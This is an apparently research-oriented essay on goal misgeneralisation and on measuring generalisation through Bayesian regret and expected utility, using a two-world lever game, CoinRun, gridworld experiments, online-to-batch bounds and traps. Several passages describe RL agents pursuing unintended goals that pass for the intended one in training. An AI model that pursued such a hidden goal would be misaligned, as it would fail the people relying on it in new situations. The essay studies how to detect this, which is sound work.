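The usual definition of goal misgeneralisation contains a "there exists" of its own. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call behaviour consistent with a goal in a given setting if it performs that task well there without further tuning, and they note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. A model misgeneralises its goal when three things hold in the test setting:

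- It has the capabilities that the intended goal needs.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The intended goal stays fixed from training to test, so the finding that the model fails at it is reliable. The "other goal", however, only has to exist in the test setting, and the assessor may pick it after seeing the results. Shah and colleagues limit this freedom in their examples by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum.

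Even so, the other goal can be hard to state. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only while there are monsters". It clearly collected too few apples, but we can't identify the goal it pursued instead precisely enough to predict what it would do in a different kind of level.

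### What has to be fixed

The utility function is the obvious thing to fix, but "get coins" doesn't fully specify one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this ambiguity with a mouse that may or may not have the goal of eating some cheese. Does it want this piece or any piece? Would it go for cheese that it could only eat later, or for cheese in a different maze? They describe the general problem as distinguishing a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another. The extra condition can go unnoticed until a new environment makes it relevant, as the maze with the gem did for colour.

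The assessor also has to specify what the utility function takes as input. Suppose a third world has a left lever that shows the player a coin but drops nothing into the tray. Stay-left scores 10 if utility depends on what the player observes and 0 if it depends on what is in the tray. Kosoy's utility functions score histories of actions and observations, so a displayed coin counts as real. She mentions an alternative, *instrumental reward functions*, which tie rewards more closely to the state of the environment. Under these, two states can earn different rewards only if some course of action would tell them apart, so a fake coin that no test could expose would still count as real. Anyone who cares about the tray itself needs a utility function over states of the world and an independent way to check what is in the tray.

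The discount rate matters just as much. In Tree Gridworld, another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns while it acts, with no separate test phase. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole area, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Shah and colleagues count the clearing as misgeneralisation because the intended goal was sustainable chopping.

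Clearing the area would have been the right thing to do if the player discounted future trees heavily enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a player can either fell one tree per step for ten steps and then have none left, or fell one every other step for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, clearing is worth about 6.5 trees and the sustainable plan about 5.3, so clearing is the better choice. With γ = 0.99, clearing is worth about 9.6 trees and the sustainable plan about 50, so clearing is a bad failure.

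In Kosoy's definition the goal includes a prior, and an assessor who doesn't fix that prior before testing can explain away almost any failure. When stay-left earns nothing in world B, she can say that it wanted coins but was certain of being in world A, which would make stay-left optimal under its prior. The penalty for dogmatic priors rules out complete certainty but has little effect on near-certainty. If the prior gives world A a weight of 1023/1024 and world B the rest, stay-left's expected total is only about 0.009 coins below try-and-switch's, so earning nothing in world B barely counts against it.

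### Stipulating the intended goal

The simplest way to fix the goal is to write down what the system is supposed to do and score it by how well it does that. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both do this when they score an agent in new levels by the reward it was trained on. The goal is set before the test, is the same for every system being compared, and is the one the owner cares about.

A poor score doesn't reveal why the system failed, though. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the bot competently and collected one penalty after another. The agent failed at the intended goal both times, but it scored lower when it navigated competently, because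 the penalties took it below the 0 or 1 that an agent acting at random usually earns. Someone who looks only at the scores can see that the agent did worse in the second test, but not that it was following the bot.

Measuring capability separately helps. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates what a system can do in controlled environments, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares the system's actual behaviour with that. A shortfall suggests that the system isn't using its abilities for this goal, but doesn't identify another goal.

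Stipulating the goal also doesn't help assess the claim that a system has a goal nobody gave it. One would expect a low score for the intended goal if the claim were true, but also if the system were simply broken.

### Taking a witness from the definition

Under this definition, a goal-directed system has some goal, so one could test generalisation against that goal. A witness for a high score in Kosoy's sense includes a utility function and a prior, and the complexity penalty has already removed most contrived candidates. The goal found this way could also be one that nobody intended.

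Fixing the goal before testing is hard in practice. Without a general way to compute description complexity, an assessor usually can't confirm that a goal is a witness, and there may be several witnesses with different implications.

Timing seems to be a more basic problem. Kosoy's definition applies to a whole policy, including its actions after histories that occur only in the new environment, so someone who has the complete policy already knows how the system behaves there. She can calculate how well it does by the witness, but this doesn't test a prediction, because the new behaviour helped to determine which goals were witnesses. If she has seen only part of the policy, she can test predictions but doesn't know whether she has a witness. The option is therefore useful for proving theorems about policies, but much less useful for assessing a system that one can only observe.

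### Inferring a goal and testing it on new environments

The remaining option is to infer a goal from behaviour in some environments and then test whether it also fits behaviour in others that were not used to choose it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes this from measuring goal-directedness. Inverse reinforcement learning seeks to identify which goal a system is optimising, while a measure of goal-directedness assesses how far the system can be seen as optimising any goal. An assessor who starts without a stated goal needs to do both.

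CoinRun shows how this can work. After seeing the agent run past the coin, Langosco and colleagues had at least two candidates for its goal, "move right" and "move to the end wall". Ordinary levels can't distinguish these goals because the wall is at the right-hand end, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent with the second goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right" because the test could have counted against it.

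The method's weakness is that behaviour never narrows the candidate goals down to one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, cite a classical result that a reward function which is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Every policy is optimal under that function, so it would also pass every test on new environments. Passing is therefore not enough, and a goal must also give some policies a lower score than others in the environments the assessor uses.

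A less trivial difficulty is what Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work, call experimental unidentifiability, where the observed behaviour is optimal for two goals that would require different behaviour in another environment. Someone who sees the agent only in world A can't tell whether its goal is coins or left pulls, however good her inference method is. She needs a prior over goals, or at least a list of candidates. In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues could list every candidate, one for each square that an agent might want to reach. They admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

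How to fix the goal depends on the claim being tested. A buyer who wants to know whether a system will do its job should stipulate that job as the goal. If the claim is that a system has some goal and will keep pursuing it in new situations, inferring the goal and then testing it on new cases is the only one of the three options that could show the claim to be false.

### Could generalisation be a matter of behaviour alone?

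Fixing the goal first would be unnecessary if generalisation were a feature of behaviour alone. That idea can be made precise in a few ways.

One could say that a policy generalises if it keeps doing the same thing in new environments. Stay-left then generalises perfectly. So does a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees, an example from Abel and colleagues.

If we instead say that a player generalises when it adapts, we still need the coins to judge whether it adapts well. Try-and-switch now comes out ahead, because nine of its ten pulls differ between the two worlds. But the same is true of the earlier player who starts on the left and changes lever whenever one pays. This player pulls left once and then right nine times in world A, and left ten times in world B, and earns almost nothing. The two players change their behaviour equally, so we can call only one of them well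 adapted by counting the coins they earn. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

Predictability is a better candidate, but it measures how well an observer's model of the player generalises, which isn't what people mean when they say that goal-directed systems cope with change. Someone who has watched a player in world A predicts its pulls in world B, and we count how many she gets right. If she predicts more left pulls, she is right ten times out of ten for stay-left and once for try-and-switch. This is useful to know about a machine and requires no goal, but the broken thermostat would do as well as anything on this test. By contrast, when Shah judges in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that the minimax player copes with reversed tic-tac-toe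 rules and the table player doesn't, he is implicitly holding the goal of winning fixed.

The objection therefore fails for the kind of generalisation that matters here. Abel and colleagues go further and conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference point whose choice is arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure, and think it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The lever example supports the claim that goal-directedness depends on a reference point, but not the claim that the choice is arbitrary. An owner who needs coins has a good reason to count coins, and once she has chosen to count them, stay-left cannot score above 0 in world B, whatever else she chooses.

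### Writing the goal down first

An assessor can avoid most of these problems by doing things in a fixed order.

1. State the goal in writing, including the utility function, whether it applies to observations or to states of the world, the discount rate and the prior. If the goal is an inferred one, list the environments that suggested it.
2. Choose new environments that are not on that list, and check that different policies would score differently there. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a maze without cheese, where wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as anything else does. A lever world in which both levers pay has the same defect.
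3. Set the score that will count as success, and compare it with what a system that ignores the goal would get. Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun by estimating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident.
4. Run the test and report the result for the goal as written.
5. If the result suggests a different goal, write that one down as a new claim and start again with environments that nobody has used yet.

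In the lever example, the assessor might write down the goal as coins in the tray, with no discounting and even odds on the two worlds, and count at least 8 coins in world B as a pass. Choosing levers at random would earn about 5. Try-and-switch passes with 9, and stay-left fails with 0. She may well suspect that stay-left's goal is to pull left, but she got that idea from world B, so she can't also use world B to test it. She could instead swap the two levers and see whether the player stays on the left or follows the lever it has been pulling.

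## Measuring generalisation as regret and as expected utility

Suppose the assessor has specified coins as the goal, with no discounting and even odds on the two lever worlds. She can score a player by the coins it collects on average across the worlds, which is its expected utility, or by the coins it misses on average, which is its Bayesian regret. Under conditions that usually hold, the two scores rank all policies in the same order, though they are useful for different things. This shared ranking is why Shimi and co-authors wrote that minimising regret translates into maximising expected utility.

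### Generalising without a test set

Most work on generalisation in machine learning separates training from testing. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the starting states of training and test episodes come from different distributions. The agent generalises if what it learned in training still works in testing.

In the online setting, training and testing are interleaved, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). The algorithm is tested on each new item by making a prediction about it before getting any feedback, and then trains on that item by updating its model.

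The first pull in the lever game can earn a coin, and it also reveals which world the player is in. In world B, a player using try-and-switch gives up one coin to learn which world it is in, then collects every coin after that. Generalising well in this setting means losing little while learning which environment one is in.

### Regret in one world and across worlds

The *regret* of a policy π in an environment μ is the utility of the best policy for that environment minus the utility that π obtains there:

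R_μ(π) = max_π′ E_μπ′[U] − E_μπ[U]

The best policy for μ may be one that only somebody who already knew μ would choose. In world B it pulls right from the start and collects ten coins, so try-and-switch, with nine, has a regret of 1. *Bayesian regret* averages these shortfalls with the weights of the prior:

BR(π) = Σ_μ ζ(μ) · R_μ(π)

The table also includes two players from earlier sections. One picks a lever at random for every pull, and the other starts on the left and switches levers whenever a pull pays.

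| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Expected utility | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-left | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Random lever | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try-and-switch | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Change lever when it pays | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

No policy can have Bayesian regret below 0.5. The first pull pays with probability 1/2 whichever lever the player chooses, and the nine remaining pulls can earn at most nine coins, so the highest possible expected utility is 9.5. Try-and-switch therefore plays this game optimally but still has some regret, because the benchmark is the score of a player who already knows which world they are in.

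Stay-left and the random player tie on both averages, even though stay-left plays perfectly in world A and fails completely in world B, while the random player is mediocre in both. An assessor who cares about this difference has to look at the regret in each world separately.

### Why the two scores agree

In every row of the table, expected utility and Bayesian regret add up to 10. This is a general fact, and it takes three steps to prove. Write V*(μ) for the utility of the best policy for μ, and put the definition of regret into the definition of Bayesian regret:

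BR(π) = Σ_μ ζ(μ) · (V*(μ) − E_μπ[U])

Next, split the sum in two:

BR(π) = Σ_μ ζ(μ) · V*(μ) − Σ_μ ζ(μ) · E_μπ[U]

The second sum is the expected utility of π, by definition. The first sum doesn't contain π at all. It is the average score of someone who always knows the environment, and it stays the same whichever policy we assess. If we call it C, then

BR(π) = C − E_ζπ[U]

A policy's Bayesian regret is C minus its expected utility, where C is the expected utility of a player who knows which world they are in. Since C is the same for every policy, the policy that minimises regret also maximises expected utility. In the lever game, C is 10 because an informed player collects ten coins in either world.

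The result also lets us compare two policies without knowing C, because C cancels. This is useful because C is often unknown, since finding the best policy for a complicated environment can be very hard. Try-and-switch earns 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 more coins of expected utility than stay-left, so its Bayesian regret must be 4.5 lower, whatever an informed player would have done. We can therefore rank systems by running them and averaging their scores.

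Regret is more useful for judging a single system, because expected utility depends on both how well the system does and how much its environments pay, and regret removes the second part. If we add a world C in which neither lever pays, and give each of the three worlds a probability of 1/3, the expected utility of try-and-switch falls to about 6.3 coins out of a possible 10, which looks mediocre. Its Bayesian regret is only 1/3 of a coin, because no player could have earned anything in world C.

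### What the equivalence assumes

The proof requires the same prior and utility function throughout. This condition is easy to break by accident, for instance when different teams compute regret and expected utility.

The mirror image of try-and-switch starts on the right. If world A has probability 0.9, try-and-switch has the lower Bayesian regret, 0.1 against 0.9. If world A has probability 0.1, the mirror image has the higher expected utility, 9.9 against 9.1. Taking the regret from one prior and the expected utility from the other would make the two measures appear to disagree about which policy is better, but only because the priors differ. Using coins as the utility function for one measure and left pulls for the other creates the same apparent disagreement.

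The benchmark must also not depend on the policy. The generalisation gap fails this condition because it compares a system with its own training score. The random player has no gap between the two lever worlds, so minimising the gap would mean choosing the random player over try-and-switch, even though try-and-switch's expected utility is 4.5 coins higher.

Any benchmark that is the same for every policy gives the right ranking, but the size of the regret depends on the benchmark and on how we divide up the prior. Suppose we treat the two lever worlds as a single environment in which a hidden coin toss decides, before the first pull, which lever will pay. The player's situation and every expected utility stay the same, but the best policy for this single environment earns 9.5, so try-and-switch now has a regret of 0. A Bayesian regret of 0.5 therefore means little until we know which environments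 it averages over. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the mixture.

Two more conditions usually go unstated. Utilities must be finite, since C minus an infinite total is meaningless, and regret must count each lost unit of utility equally. *Generalizing the Regret* (Mussi and Metelli, 2025) drops the second condition. It studies multi-armed bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers, each with a fixed but unknown average payoff. The usual regret is the sum, over all pulls, of the difference between the best lever's average payoff and that of the lever pulled. The paper applies a function g to each difference before summing.

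If g is the square, for example, losing half a coin on each of two pulls adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the regret, while losing a whole coin on one pull adds 1. The two players have the same expected utility but no longer the same regret. In practice, the change may matter less than this example suggests. Mussi and Metelli prove that UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, stays within a constant factor of one of the theoretical limits on g-regret for any g without modification.

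### Longer runs

If the game lasts T pulls instead of ten, try-and-switch still loses nothing in world A and one coin in world B. Its Bayesian regret is 0.5 coins for any T, so its average regret per pull is 0.5/T, which is 0.05 coins for ten pulls and 0.0005 for a thousand. Stay-left's Bayesian regret is T/2, so its average regret is half a coin per pull however many pulls there are.

Regret is the usual mathematical test of whether a system learns. If regret per step shrinks towards zero, the system ends up doing about as well as one that knew its environment from the start. If it levels off at a positive number, the system keeps making the same mistake.

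Try-and-switch passes the test only because a single pull reveals which world the player is in. Suppose instead that the good lever pays nine times out of ten and the bad one pays once in ten. The first pull now points to the wrong lever a tenth of the time. Since try-and-switch never changes levers after acting on that pull, a player who makes this error loses 0.8 coins per pull on average for the rest of the game. Over a thousand pulls, the strategy's Bayesian regret is about 80 coins.

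A more patient player could pull the left lever eleven times and stay with it only if it paid at least six times. This test costs 8.8 coins in world B, but it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The player's Bayesian regret over a thousand pulls is about 4.6 coins. In a much longer game, even this small chance of error would become expensive, so the player would need a longer test or would have to keep counting payouts while playing. Good online learners lengthen their tests automatically, so their total loss from testing and mistakes grows more slowly than the number of pulls.

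### A guarantee for each environment

An average can hide a disaster in one environment, as stay-left's does. But it can hide only so much. Regret is never negative, because no policy does better in an environment than the best policy for it. The Bayesian regret is therefore at least as large as the contribution of any one environment. If environment μ has prior weight w, then

BR(π) ≥ w · R_μ(π), and so R_μ(π) ≤ BR(π) / w

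For try-and-switch, the bound is 0.5 divided by 1/2, which is 1. Its regret in world B equals this bound because its regret in world A is zero. For the random player, the bound is 5 divided by 1/2, which is 10, but its regret is only 5 in each world. So the bound is exact when all the regret occurs in one environment and loose when the regret is spread out.

We can call low Bayesian regret a form of generalisation because this inequality covers every environment with some weight in the prior, including those in which nobody has observed the system. The inequality also means that one bad failure in an environment with substantial weight is enough to refute a claim of low Bayesian regret. For example, an assessor who sees stay-left miss ten coins in world B can conclude that its Bayesian regret is at least 5 without testing it anywhere else.

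The guarantee is weak for unlikely environments. Under the Solomonoff prior, an environment that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If a policy's Bayesian regret stayed at 0.5 coins however long it played, its regret in that environment could still be as high as 524,288 coins. In a game with fewer pulls than that, the policy could fail completely without violating the bound. Over 52 million pulls, the bound guarantees that the policy misses at most about one coin per hundred pulls. With a broad prior, a guarantee for unusual environments therefore becomes informative only in very long runs, and it doesn't cover environments that the prior leaves out.

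The bound also requires the right benchmark. If we measured both lever worlds against 9.5 coins, the most that an uninformed player can expect, try-and-switch would have a regret of −0.5 in world A and 0.5 in world B. The average regret would be zero, and dividing it by 1/2 would give a bound of zero for world B, which is below the actual regret of 0.5. Changing the benchmark in this way doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but the bound no longer holds for individual environments.

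### From regret to performance on new data

Someone who buys a trained system may only want to know how well it will work on new cases once learning has stopped, not how much it lost while learning. For a large class of problems, we can also use low regret during learning to judge this, by an argument called *online-to-batch conversion*.

This literature uses a slightly different benchmark for regret, the best single rule that someone could have chosen in hindsight and applied in every round. Ben Recht, in Theory of Computing Report's *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), calls this a weird setup because it compares a player who can change strategy at will with an omniscient one who must repeat the same move. He doubts that the resulting bounds are useful on their own when an adversary chooses the data, and thinks their value comes from what they imply when the data are independent random draws.

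A repeated lever game illustrates the conversion. Each morning a new ten-pull machine arrives, and a fresh coin toss decides whether it is type A or type B. A learner uses stay-left for the first 20 mornings and try-and-switch for the next 80. On each of the first 20 mornings, it is expected to earn 4.5 fewer coins than if it had used try-and-switch from the start. The total expected loss is 90 coins, or an average of 0.9 per morning over all 100 mornings.

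Now suppose we stop the learning, pick one of the 100 mornings at random, and install that morning's policy for good. With probability 0.2 this is stay-left, which misses 5 coins on average, and with probability 0.8 it is try-and-switch, which misses 0.5. The expected loss on a new machine is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 coins. This equals the 0.5 coins that try-and-switch would miss plus the learner's average regret of 0.9.

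The same sum works for any learner, as long as the mornings are independent. The learner chooses each policy before it sees that morning's machine, so its loss that morning is a fair sample of how the policy would do on a new machine. The argument doesn't apply to the pulls within a single morning, because they all come from the same machine.

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, developed this into guarantees that hold with high probability and for any online algorithm. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's total loss over n independent examples is M. If averaging several predictions never costs more than the average of their losses, as with squared error, one can combine all the rules from the run into a single rule that predicts their average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of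 this rule on a new example is at most

M/n + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

The second term allows for luck. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.024. So if a learner's average loss during the run is 0.10, the resulting rule has an expected loss of at most about 0.125, with 95% confidence.

By the definition of regret, M/n is the average loss of the best fixed rule on those examples plus the regret per example. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) states that, on average over possible data sets, the combined rule's expected loss on new data is at most that of any fixed rule plus the regret bound divided by n. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022) gives a version that holds with high probability. Its allowance for luck is larger because the fixed rule may also have done unusually well or badly on the sample.

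Averaging makes no sense for some problems, such as those where each prediction is either right or wrong. For these, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues choose one rule from the run. They score each rule on the examples that arrived after the algorithm produced it, and add a penalty that is larger when fewer examples remained. Nick Littlestone's older method needed a separate validation set to choose the rule, whereas theirs uses all the data for learning.

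### Bounding the gap itself

Developers train many systems on a fixed data set rather than online, and for these systems the generalisation gap needs explaining. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) derives bounds on this gap from regret in an imaginary game.

In the game, an online player chooses a rule, or a probability distribution over rules, before seeing each training example in turn. The player's penalty is the rule's loss on that example minus its expected loss on fresh data. Because the player chooses before seeing the example, the rule's expected loss on it equals its expected loss on fresh data. The player's expected penalty is therefore zero whatever it chooses, which is why Lugosi and Neu call the game "hopeless".

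The player's regret is measured against a competitor who plays the final trained rule in every round. This competitor has an unfair advantage, because the training procedure has already seen all the examples. If the trained rule does better on its training data than on fresh data, the competitor's average cost per round is negative and equals exactly minus the generalisation gap. The player's average cost stays near zero, so its regret per round is about equal to the gap. So if some online strategy is certain to have low regret against this competitor, the gap must be small.

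Lugosi and Neu's basic bound makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ regret/n + √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and σ² is an upper limit on the expected squared loss of any rule. The square-root term allows for chance, since the player's average cost will be close to zero but rarely exactly zero. Nobody has to run the online strategy, because a proof that it has low regret is enough.

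The bound doesn't wrongly imply that a rule that memorises its data will generalise. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the trained rule has memorised them all. It makes no errors on the training data and is wrong half the time on new data, so the gap is 1/2. The competitor's cost is −1/2 in every round, and every online player has an average regret of about 1/2. So no strategy can guarantee low regret against such a competitor.

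When a guarantee does exist, it depends on how surprising the trained rule is. One of Lugosi and Neu's results, for losses between 0 and 1, bounds the gap by

√((3D + 9) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training procedure's output and a prior over rules chosen before seeing the data, with natural logarithms. If the procedure outputs a single rule to which the prior gave a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, D is about 69. With a million examples and δ = 0.05 the gap is then at most about 0.016, and with 10,000 examples it is at most about 0.16. As with the bound for single environments, the guarantee is stronger for things that the prior made likely. But the prior here is over rules that a system might learn, whereas ζ is over environments it might face.

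A small gap between training loss and loss on new data doesn't mean good performance, because a player at chance level on both also has a small gap. Lugosi and Neu bound only how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss, so a buyer would also need to know that the training loss is low. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the loss on new data directly.

### Acting well without knowing the environment

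In reinforcement learning, a system can often gather information before it commits to a course of action. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes generalisation a different problem than it is in ordinary prediction.

Their opening example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training for the highest reward teaches it to rely on maps. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, peeking would have been better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

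Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar case with pictures of clothing. They used DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent to name the item in a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong answer and had to keep guessing until it was right. On new pictures it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer forever, as stay-left does in world B. An agent that worked by elimination, starting with the answer it was most confident in and then trying the next, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

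Suppose an agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it always chooses the most likely label, there is a 40% chance that it loses a point at every step, for a discounted total of 10 points, so its expected loss is 4. Elimination reduces the expected loss to 0.49, because it loses one point with probability 0.3 and 1.9 points with probability 0.1. An agent that knew the label would lose nothing, so these expected losses are also the Bayesian regrets.

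Ghosh and colleagues explain both examples with what they call an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment. After training, several environments are still consistent with everything the agent has seen. A prior and the training data together determine the probability of each. In the epistemic POMDP, one of these environments is drawn at random with these probabilities at the start of every episode, and the agent can't see which. This makes even a fully observable task partially observable, because the agent doesn't know what its observations imply.

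They then prove that a policy's expected test score equals its score in this constructed problem, provided that the true environment is drawn from the prior. This score is again an expected utility, where ζ is now given by the probabilities of the environments after training. By the equation above, the policy that generalises best is the one with the lowest Bayesian regret over the environments that training has not ruled out.

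Such a policy generally needs a memory, because what has happened so far in an episode is evidence about the environment. A policy without memory usually does best by acting partly at random. In the clothing task, the best memoryless policy chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. If two labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses them 75% and 25% of the time.

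The best policy may even take actions that are wrong in every possible environment. Imagine a machine with eight levers, only one of which pays a coin per pull, and a button that pays nothing but lights up the good lever. A player who knew which lever was good would never press the button. A player who doesn't know, and has ten pulls, earns nine coins by using the first one to press the button, but an average of 6.5 by trying the levers one after another. An assessor who judged each action by whether it was best in the actual environment would mark the better player down for pressing the button.

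To test the idea on harder problems, Ghosh and colleagues built an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels, penalises each for disagreeing with a policy that combines all four, and uses the combined policy at test time. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. When they cut the maze game's training levels to 50, further training made PPO worse on new levels, until it scored below the random policy it had started from, but LEEP avoided this decline.

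These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Training several policies without the disagreement penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of the gain may come from combining policies. LEEP also chooses actions from its current observation, without the memory that elimination requires. Ghosh and colleagues describe LEEP as a crude approximation that uses few samples.

Researchers have since applied the framework to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this as an epistemic POMDP because the record covers only some situations, which leaves the system uncertain about what happens in the others. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the same idea and distinguishes it from meta-reinforcement learning,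 where the system will face many tasks from a known distribution. In the offline case there is only one true environment, but the system doesn't know which of many possible environments it is. We saw the same distinction in the lever worlds, between two possible environments and one environment with a random start. *Align While Search* (2025) applies a closely related model to language-model agents in simulated homes, where the unknowns include the layout of objects.

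Finding the best policy is usually infeasible. *EUBRL* (2025) explains that an exact planner would have to consider every belief state the agent might reach, and there are typically far too many. A common shortcut is to plan as if the agent's current beliefs will never change, then act, update the beliefs and plan again. In the original lever game this shortcut loses nothing, because a player who starts on the left will switch as soon as the first pull fails. On the machine with eight levers it loses 2.5 coins on average. A planner that ignores how its beliefs will change expects a one-in-eight chance of a coin from each lever and nothing from the button, so it never presses it.

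## Where low regret and high expected utility come apart

On the machine with eight levers and a button, the best policy starts by pressing the button, which is the wrong first move in all eight possible environments. Kosoy makes the same point about AIXI, which is optimal on average under its prior but need not be optimal in any particular environment. Pressing the button leads to a shortfall of one coin however long the run lasts, so it hardly matters. In other environments the shortfall grows with every step, so even the policy with the highest expected utility has high regret.

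The two scores still rank policies in the same order, because Bayesian regret is a constant minus expected utility. But there may be no policy with low regret, in which case an assessor can't use low regret to tell whether a system has learned.

### When the first pull is final

In a version of the lever game where the first pull locks the choice, a player who starts on the left earns ten coins in world A and nothing in world B, and a player who starts on the right earns the reverse. If the two worlds are equally likely, every policy has an expected utility of 5. A player who knows which world they are in collects ten coins, so every policy also has a Bayesian regret of 5. Over T pulls the regret is T/2, or half a coin per pull however long the run.

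No policy can have regret below T/2 in both worlds. If a player chooses left with probability p, the regret is (1 − p)T in world A and pT in world B. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

An irreversible step like this, after which good outcomes are no longer possible, is a *trap*. Kosoy's example has two environments and two actions. In the first environment, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every step for ever, and action B leads to +1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The wrong choice yields 2 less reward per step than the right one, for ever, so no regret bound can cover both environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the same example with Heaven and Hell, and notes that the real world is full of traps, most notably death.

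Learning theorists call a class of environments *learnable* if suitable policies bring regret per step towards zero in every environment as runs get longer. When a class is learnable and the prior gives each environment some weight, maximising expected utility, which is an average over environments, is enough to guarantee this in each one. But one pair like the locked lever worlds makes the whole class unlearnable. The class of all computable environments contains many such pairs, so AIXI has no such guarantee.

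Expected utility is still well defined when there are traps, and so is g, because it only compares expected utilities. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy recalls discussing whether to define intelligence by shrinking regret or by optimality under a prior, and notes that traps are a problem only for the first definition.

The second option makes the best policy very hard to find in practice. In a popular shortcut called posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, then updates its beliefs and draws again. This approaches the best possible performance when there are no traps, but Kosoy warns that the agent will almost certainly fall into any trap given enough time. For example, a player using this method might face a button that either doubles all payments or ends them, and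 believe there is a 1% chance that it doubles them. The player learns nothing about the button without pressing it, so each new draw has a 1% chance of leading them to press it. After 500 draws, the chance that they have pressed it is over 99%.

Exact planning avoids this mistake, but it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Kosoy reports that this holds even when the environments are deterministic, and that approximating the best policy is also hard.

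### Asking someone who knows

The locked game would be easy for a player who could ask which lever pays. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances.

Multiplying the chances of surviving each round sets a much stricter standard than averaging them. An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each round has a near-perfect average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret, not just regret per round, to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. Its agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and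 asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary online setting, an algorithm exists that makes both regret and the rate of questions approach zero. Regret is measured against the mentor, so an agent can have low regret and still make all the mentor's mistakes.

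### Averages and worst cases

When regret can't vanish in every environment, one can still try to minimise *worst-case regret*, the largest regret over all environments in the class. This criterion can differ sharply from expected utility. Suppose world A has a prior probability of 0.9. One player starts on the left, and another tosses a coin to choose the first lever. In the unlocked game, both change levers if the first pull pays nothing.

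| Game | First pull | Expected utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Left | 9.9 | 1 |
| Unlocked | Coin toss | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Locked | Left | 9 | 10 |
| Locked | Coin toss | 5 | 5 |

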